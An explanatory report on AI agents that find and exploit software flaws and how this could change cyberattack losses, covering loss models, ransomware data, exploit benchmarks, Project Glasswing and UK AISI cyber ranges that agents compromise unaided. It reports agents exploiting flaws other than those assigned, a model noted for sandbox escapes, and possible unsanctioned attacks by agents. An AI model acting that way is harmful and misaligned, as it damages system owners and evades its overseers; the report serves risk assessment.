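# How AI systems that exploit software flaws could change the losses from cyberattacks

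## How does a software flaw become a financial loss?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or stop it working, without its owner's permission. Criminals do this for money, and governments do it to spy, to sabotage or, in North Korea's case, to raise funds. Many attacks need nothing more technical than a convincing email. Others exploit flaws in software, and finding and exploiting those flaws has long been skilled and fairly slow work. AI systems can now do much of it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents can search for flaws, write code to exploit them and move through a simulated company network without human help. How much money this could cost depends on the agents' skill, but also on how attackers make money, how quickly companies repair their systems, and how much a day without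 computers costs a hospital or a factory.

### From flaw to intrusion

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working means of using a flaw. A flaw can sit in a program for years without doing any harm. A researcher who finds one will normally tell the software's maker, while a criminal will keep it secret and use it. Once told, the maker writes a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. A flaw is a zero-day while the maker has no fix to offer. Once it is public, usually together with a patch, it is a known flaw, or N-day. Known flaws remain dangerous because a patch protects only the machines that have it installed. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can get into a system through a flaw because no patch exists or nobody has installed it.

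The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US company that keeps credit records on consumers, went through every stage from public warning to theft. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the fullest account. On 8 March 2017 a US government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building web applications. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw. They found it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, got in with ready-made software and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing at that point. Equifax had circulated the warning internally, but its mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for patching the portal never received it. A network scan a week later also missed the portal.

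On 13 May attackers, possibly the same people, entered the portal again and this time searched it. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get from the 3 databases attached to the portal to 48 others unrelated to it. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small portions over encrypted connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but the device relied on a digital certificate that had expired about ten months before the breach, so the traffic went uninspected. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate and saw signs of an intrusion. It had lasted about 76 days, and the attackers had reached personal data on at least 145.5 million people.

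Equifax's portal was exposed for 144 days, from the public warning about the Struts flaw until the company took the portal offline on 30 July. The flaw explains only how the attackers first got in. It stayed unpatched because of an outdated mailing list, and passwords stored in readable form let the attackers get from that one portal into 51 databases. If Equifax had fixed either problem, the loss would probably have been far smaller. This is one reason why the number of flaws that people or AI systems find is a poor guide to the money lost.

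### Kinds of loss

An intruder who has got this far can steal money or data, or shut down the victim's systems and demand payment to restore them. Extortion gangs usually use ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, and often threaten to publish stolen files as well.

The ransom is the part of the loss that makes the news. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. Whether or not it pays, the victim loses sales while its systems are down, has to rebuild them, and may face lawsuits and lose customers.

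When attackers steal funds, the amount taken is a fair first measure of the loss. North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The loss from stolen data is harder to put a figure on, because the company still has its data and pays the resulting costs over several years. Surnow puts Equifax's costs at $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, for a total of $1.8 billion or more. It is debatable whether the security improvements count as a loss, since Equifax got better security for its money, and excluding them more than halves the total. A fall in the victim's share price is also a real loss to investors, but it partly reflects the same expected costs, so adding it to the total would count some of the money twice.

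KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), a study for the UK government, uses three cost categories from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Costs in anticipation are what firms spend on protection and insurance, whether or not they are attacked. Costs as a consequence include ransoms, damaged reputation and lost working time. Costs in response include investigators, lawyers, fines and new equipment. KPMG averaged the breakdowns in several industry reports and found that, excluding anticipation, about 55% of costs were consequences and 45% were responses. The split is only illustrative. In one of those reports, consequences make up 72% of the cost if lost business is counted and 45% if it isn't.

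Some of the harm falls on others and doesn't appear in the victim's financial accounts. People whose details the thieves took may face fraud in their names, and a supplier loses orders when an attack shuts down a customer's factory.

### The four-factor formula

To see how AI could change these losses it helps to split them into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the organisation SaferAI, build their models of attacks by people from four factors, and multiplying these gives the loss to expect in a year:

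**expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

Expected annual loss is the average of all possible yearly losses, weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts per year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 5,000 attempts, 100 successes and a yearly loss of $100 million. If AI doubled the number of attempts, raised the success rate to 3% and raised the damage per success to $1.5 million, the yearly loss would be $450 million.

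| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $450 million | 4.5 |

No factor more than doubled, and yet the loss is 4.5 times as large.

The probability of success similarly depends on several parts. An attack is a series of steps, such as getting in, gaining wider access and reaching something valuable, and it fails if any necessary step fails. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of each step separately. If an attack has five steps and each works 46% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If each step works 50% of the time, that rises to about 3%. So an improvement that would hardly show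 in a test of any one skill can increase the number of successful attacks by about half. But an AI system that is very good at four steps and very bad at the fifth adds little, unless a person takes over the fifth.

Multiplying averages underestimates the loss when the groups that succeed most often also do the most damage. Suppose half of the 100 groups succeed 1% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, while the other half succeed 3% of the time and do $1.5 million. The average success rate is still 2% and the average damage still $1 million, but the yearly loss is $125 million instead of $100 million. Murray and colleagues therefore model separate scenarios, each with its own kind of attacker, target and method. Their initial categories allow 560 combinations, which they narrow down to the most plausible and important ones. For each scenario, they first estimate the loss without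 AI and then the uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI compared with the same attacker without it.

### Frequency and severity

Insurers usually combine the four factors into two. Frequency is the number of successful attacks in a year, and severity is the cost of each one. In the invented example, frequency rose from 100 to 300 and severity rose from $1 million to $1.5 million.

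A single figure for severity doesn't show how much losses vary between attacks. KPMG notes that the distribution of costs usually has a long tail, with a very small number of very costly attacks. For example, if 99 of 100 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs $100 million, the total is $109.9 million, and that one attack accounts for 91% of it. The average is about $1.1 million, although no victim lost close to that amount. A survey that missed the $100 million loss would produce an average of $100,000 and a total about a tenth of the true one.

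The same problem arises over time. An event that costs $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, as much as the entire expected loss in the invented case before AI. Most decades would contain no such event, and anyone judging by those decades alone would conclude that the risk did not exist. Some statistical fits to recorded cyber losses give extreme losses so much probability that the expected loss is infinite. If those fits are right, the average of recorded losses will never settle, however many years of records accumulate. The largest totals may come from an accumulation event, in which one cause leads to losses at many organisations at the same time.

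AI could therefore raise expected losses a great deal without any visible change in an ordinary year. It could also cause many more small attacks while barely changing total losses.

### Why the totals are uncertain

Two US government agencies give very different figures for ransomware, even though its losses should be among the easier ones to count, since there is a demand and often a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints from victims, puts ransomware losses at $12.5 million for 2024 and $32.3 million for 2025. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, uses reports filed by financial institutions. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) lists about $734 million in payments for 2024, about 59 times the FBI's figure for that year.

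The FBI had more cases than FinCEN, 3,156 complaints against 1,476 incidents, so a shortage of complaints cannot be the main reason for its lower total. Instead, the total is missing amounts. The FBI says it normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and outside repair work, and that some victims report no amount at all. Its 2024 total averages less than $4,000 per complaint, whereas the median payment in FinCEN's data was $155,257. FinCEN's total is also imperfect, because it includes attempted payments and a bank's report can include legitimate transfers alongside the ransom. Neither agency's total measures the cost of downtime.

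The FBI's figures are also a poor guide to how ransomware losses change from year to year. Reported losses fell from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024 and then rose to $32.3 million, while the number of complaints rose steadily. A handful of victims could cause swings that large by stating or omitting the amount they lost.

The FBI's headline total of $20.877 billion in losses for 2025 covers much more than cyberattacks. About 85% of it comes from fraud that uses the internet, such as fake investment schemes. The five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats, which include ransomware and data breaches, account for about $518 million, or 2.5%.

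Many victims tell nobody about an attack. Companies don't want to appear vulnerable and worry about liability, according to *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data*, a National Academies news release about an FBI-sponsored study. A bank that has lost client data, for example, has to weigh its duty to tell clients against the risk of appearing to have had poor defences.

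Even where data exist, estimates of losses depend on what counts as a cyberattack. KPMG took its costs from a dataset by the research firm Cyentia, in which 23.3% of the "attacks" are accidental disclosures, meaning data left open by mistake. Scams and fraud make up 1.4% of the events in that dataset but 18.4% of the cost, so excluding them would cut the total by nearly a fifth. KPMG estimated that the average ransomware attack costs £210,128. It compared this with a median recovery cost of just under £500,000 in one industry report and a median cost of £17,000 in another.

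KPMG put the average cost of a significant attack on a UK business at £194,729, using mostly American data. It combined this with a British survey of how often firms suffer an attack that does harm and costs at least £500, and reached a national estimate of £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of GDP, which it describes as "indicative only". The average is a geometric mean, which gives little weight to extreme values. That is sensible for describing a typical attack but hard to defend as the basis for a total. For the 100 imaginary attacks above, the geometric mean is about $107,000, and multiplying it by 100 gives $10.7 million, when the real sum is $109.9 million. On this basis alone, £14.7 billion is probably too low, but Cyentia's data lean towards incidents large enough to become public, which pushes the estimate up. It is not clear which error is larger.

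Estimates of global losses are even less reliable. CyberScoop's *Insurers*, an older news story about a survey from an insurance industry think tank, gives a range from around $100 billion to more than $1 trillion. Many of these estimates come from sources with an interest in inflating them, probably including firms that sell security products. Victims, however, have reasons to keep their figures low. *A Review of the Economic Costs of Cyber Incidents* (2024), from the World Bank, also identifies a "vast variety of unfounded estimates" and adds that indirect costs are hard to assess.

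A ratio, such as the 4.5 in the invented case, is more reliable than a dollar total because if the starting level is wrong by a constant factor, the error cancels out.

### Where AI enters the formula

AI could increase the number of attackers by supplying skills that otherwise take years to learn. It could raise the number of attempts per attacker by doing work that now takes up a criminal group's time, such as searching for targets and adapting an exploit to each one. Finding zero-days more effectively would raise the probability of success, as would developing exploits for known flaws faster, which lets attackers strike earlier in the exposure window. An agent that moves through a network quickly could increase both the probability of success and the damage, because it may reach more systems before anyone notices. Murray and colleagues also ask experts to consider whether AI would increase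 the damage by helping attackers obtain larger ransoms.

An unsanctioned attack, meaning one that an AI agent carries out without anyone asking it to, fits the formula less well. A count of criminal groups would not include these attackers, and the damage could be quite different from that of a crime for profit because the agent may not be after money.

The four factors will not necessarily rise together. If AI brings in another 100 groups that are half as skilled as the existing ones, the loss in the original invented case rises by 50% instead of doubling, because the newcomers lower the average success rate. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, or to notice intruders sooner. With attempts doubled and damage at $1.5 million, they would have to cut the success rate from 3% to about 0.67% to return the yearly loss to $100 million.

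## How good are AI systems at finding and exploiting software flaws?

Finding an unknown flaw, turning a flaw into a working exploit and fixing a flaw are separate abilities, and an AI model can be much better at one than at another. A criminal who wants a zero-day has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, while one who uses known flaws only has to build the exploit. Defenders need to find flaws and fix them, and they build exploits mainly to check how serious a flaw is. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was still substantially behind another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them.

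### The early tests

Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for what counts as success. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into small programs built for the competition to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The designers planted those flaws for players to find, so they may be a poor guide to real software. BountyBench, from 2025, also has 40 tasks but uses real programs. CyberGym, also from 2025, uses 1,507 past flaws in real software. The AI agent gets a description of a flaw and has to write code that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if the same code does not crash the patched version.

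In CyberGym, the agent starts from a description of the flaw and has to crash the program, so the benchmark tests neither discovery nor full exploitation, which would mean controlling the program. In June 2026 a specialised model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, scored 85.6% on it, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. These differences mean little. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to work from. It suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score, and it considers Cybench essentially saturated as well.

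In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure its abilities. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that benchmarks more generally were becoming too easy for leading models.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a much harder test. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, which would reveal the cause. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs code with privileges an outsider should never have. To prove success, it must retrieve a protected flag. An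 AI judge then reads the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

In these runs, the researchers had switched off the standard defences that make flaws in modern software harder to exploit. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Under these conditions, which are closer to real use, the best model exploited about 5% of the flaws. That rate is low for an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, but an attacker who can choose among hundreds needs only a few that work.

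The scores probably understate what the models could do. Each agent had a single attempt, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended its time to six hours. All the runs together solved 239 tasks. Some tasks may also be impossible, because the researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of exploit even with the defences off. The agents often got in through a flaw other than the one in the task, which didn't count. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times. In a few cases the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another, so those runs tested its ability to find flaws rather than to exploit a given one.

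The results could also overstate what attackers could do with these models. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself, gave the model some additional instructions and used only a Claude-based judge. When Wang and colleagues compared such a judge with human experts, it was right in 56 of 58 cases and too lenient in the other two, so relying on it probably had little effect. The test also leaves out Windows, iPhones and Android phones. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit when OpenAI's default filters were turned back on.

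Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, or roughly $260 for each of its 120 working exploits when failed tasks are included. An exploit that also gets past the standard defences would cost several times as much, though probably still far less than a specialist's time.

### Scores in late 2026

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had the best published ExploitGym score, 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The September scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its general-purpose model of that name.

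| Month (2026) | Model | ExploitGym score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Neowin |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI |
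| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Radar Digital |

GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled between May and June, probably because the test conditions differed. Wang and colleagues stopped every attempt after two hours, which cut GPT-5.5 off on 36% of the tasks, while OpenAI ran its September models without the six-hour limit it mentions. The rise from 17.5% to 48.5% in six months therefore doesn't mean that ability nearly tripled. OpenAI's general-purpose models are easier to compare with one another, and they rose from 25.95% in June to 42.4% in September. If about 65% of the flaws allow a working exploit, GPT-6 Cyber has solved around three-quarters of the solvable tasks, and ExploitGym too will soon have few solvable tasks left to measure progress.

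Tests built from old flaws may also overstate a model's skill, because the model may have read about those flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 past flaws in the same browser component. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was worried about this, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

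Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The original ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while the new version tests for complete exploits, and some of its 20 flaws may not allow one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new version, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the length of its attempts. Astra's lead is large on either figure. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

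All these tests give the agent a flaw to exploit. Agents do worse when they have to find the flaw themselves. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs a benchmark called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels and exploited several zero-days. But most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

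BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports how AI agents did on 100 web-based targets without source code or hints. As of late November, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. This figure is useful because criminals attacking a company's own website usually have no source code either. However, the project is small, sells training material for AI security, and lists no Mythos model, so 22% is not the limit of what AI can do.

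Experts working with Astra got further than the benchmarks alone suggest. In tests for OpenAI, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an exploit that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and rated its cyber risk "Critical", the highest rating and one OpenAI had not given a model before. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser and produced 948 exploits on Linux, though several exploits may use the same flaw. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that only authorised security researchers can use the model. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2, released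 in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Fixing flaws

There is less evidence on how well AI systems fix flaws. In a good test, the agent has to remove a flaw from a real program without breaking anything else. The security company Endor Labs used a benchmark of this kind in June 2026 to test Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Fable's changes passed the functional tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0%. Endor Labs sells security products and designed the benchmark, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

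Results from practical use look better. Companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's Claude Security tool and the older Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure leaves out failed attempts, and the companies' own programmers could check and correct each patch. Both results could be right if AI is useful for writing patches but its patches are not yet reliable enough to install unchecked.

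### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for flaws. After about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades for how much harm a flaw could do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found while testing Mythos Preview on one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

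Anthropic has not published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were confirmed, exploited or patched. It has published figures for a separate search, which used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

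*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November, and the newer totals also include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
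| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the programme prioritises the more serious ones. "Confirmed" is also a fairly weak standard, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws in code that an attacker normally can't reach. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to the maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms.

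The dashboard doesn't report how many flaws are exploitable. The number patched is the strongest evidence that the flaws matter, since a maintainer thought each one worth fixing. But it undercounts real flaws, because maintainers need time to write patches and some fix flaws without announcing it. The patch count also doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's findings. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its public list showed 27 fixed flaws and had not changed in nearly three weeks. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the list went without an update until the project was almost five months old. The list now has 7,349 entries, most of them coded fingerprints of findings whose details are still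 secret. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check whether they match the fingerprints.

### Were the abilities overstated?

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied in its June review that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. It added that other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher.

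Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers the advance in exploitation clear. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is only weak evidence about how much harm such models could do, because OpenAI's filters blocked its use for exploitation and because test scores don't show what criminals will do with a model.

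The sceptics had a better case on discovery. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded flaws rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This only partly supports the sceptics, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

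Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data and one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. It also raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right for curl, but those tools had already examined its code, and most software has never been checked so thoroughly. A model's ability to find flaws in less scrutinized software probably matters more to an attacker.

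Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This is less impressive than a large increase in raw ability, but it could matter a great deal in practice because people have to check each finding. Whether Mythos Preview was exceptional also matters less than it did, because by September GPT-6 Astra had a higher ExploitGym score than Mythos Preview's successors.

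### Exploits priced in stolen funds

Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, from 2025, tries to measure how much money an AI agent could steal, which none of the benchmarks above do. It uses 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to rules in their code. The agent receives a contract's code and has to find a flaw and exploit it in a simulation. Its score is the value of the funds it takes. By 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview could exploit every flaw that Anthropic tested.

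The program itself holds the money, so a thief who exploits the flaw can take it directly, without finding a buyer for stolen data or negotiating a ransom. The simulated total is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much could have been stolen.

However, this measure is a poor forecast of losses. Every contract in the set had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how many contracts in use today have one. A few large contracts can also dominate the total, just as a few very costly attacks can dominate a year's losses. A real thief might have to sell the currency at a lower price, or an exchange might freeze it. The method also doesn't work for most other software. A hospital's booking system, for example, has no balance to steal, and the loss from an attack depends on how long the hospital is without the system and what it does in the meantime.

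### Why flaws are not attacks

The 10,000 flaws that Project Glasswing found were already in the software, so finding them raised the count of known flaws without making the software worse. A flaw leads to an attack only if someone with a reason to attack learns of it while systems are still exposed, can reach it on a worthwhile target, and has an exploit that works against that target's defences. It may never lead to an attack if the software's maker finds and patches it first, but a single flaw in a widely used program can lead to thousands of attacks.

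Extra flaws are also of little use to a criminal who already has enough ways in. The attackers who breached Equifax used a known flaw, two months after a warning about it was issued. Zero-days matter more against organisations that patch quickly, because known flaws rarely work there.

Finding and patching a flaw prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found it too. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that AI could find, and a defender and an attacker each find 100 of them at random. On average, 10 will be the same, so if the defender patches everything it found, the attacker still has 90. If the program has only 120 such flaws, about 83 will be the same, and the attacker will have about 17 left.

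Nobody knows which case better describes most software. ExploitGym provides some evidence, although it tests exploitation and not discovery. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Models from rival companies can evidently exploit many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who search first. But GPT-5.5 also solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview did not, and an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

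## Can AI systems break into a whole network unaided?

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine, and the valuable data is often somewhere else. The Equifax attackers, for example, still had more to do after they got into the dispute portal. An AI agent that could carry out a whole intrusion alone would save a criminal group most of its skilled work. By late 2026 the best agents could do this reliably on a well-protected simulated network with no security staff. Nobody has published a comparable test on a network that staff were actively defending.

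### Many steps in a row

An agent can't use a password it hasn't found, so the steps of an intrusion have to succeed in order, and small differences in reliability have a large effect over a long attack. If every step has the same chance of working and the agent gets one try at each, the chance of completing a 32-step attack is:

**chance of completing the attack = (chance per step)³²**

| Chance that each step works | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
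|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19.4% |
| 98% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 72.5% |

A rise from 90% to 95% makes a complete attack more than five times as likely.

Real agents can try again when a step fails, which greatly improves their chances of completing an attack. Suppose each try at a step works 70% of the time. With one try per step, the agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 attacks. With up to three tries per step, it would succeed in 42% of attacks. Retrying has little downside in a simulation, but in a real company each failed try gives somebody another chance to notice the attack.

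AI models have also been bad at recovering from failure. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Researchers test the whole sequence of tasks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attackers or defenders. The agent gets a goal and has to work out the steps itself.

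### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, began with two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from exploring it to taking full control. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limited each run to a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker can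 get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

The best single run reached step 22 of 32, which is less than half of the attack when measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated that an expert would take about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, or about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 and 48 minutes per step for the last ten. On the industrial range, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third.

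In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it would handle industrial equipment.

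AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results and points out that a model can improve noticeably between releases. With ten attempts per model, some of the gap between the two on The Last Ones could be luck. A small difference in how often each step works could also produce it. In the simple formula above, a model finishes 3 attempts in 10 if each step works 96.3% of the time, and 6 in 10 if each step works 98.4% of the time.

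Both ranges were easy targets. The agents started with access to the network, and there were no defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, used different ranges and called current systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems' results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences after getting in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports that by August the ability to break into a weakly defended company network was no longer limited to a few closed models.

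### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. The network had also been through a security design review, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

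The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its computers (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it. The agents had one goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. They started without login details or instructions on how to do this.

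| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The medians are a better guide to a typical run than those figures, which headlines used.

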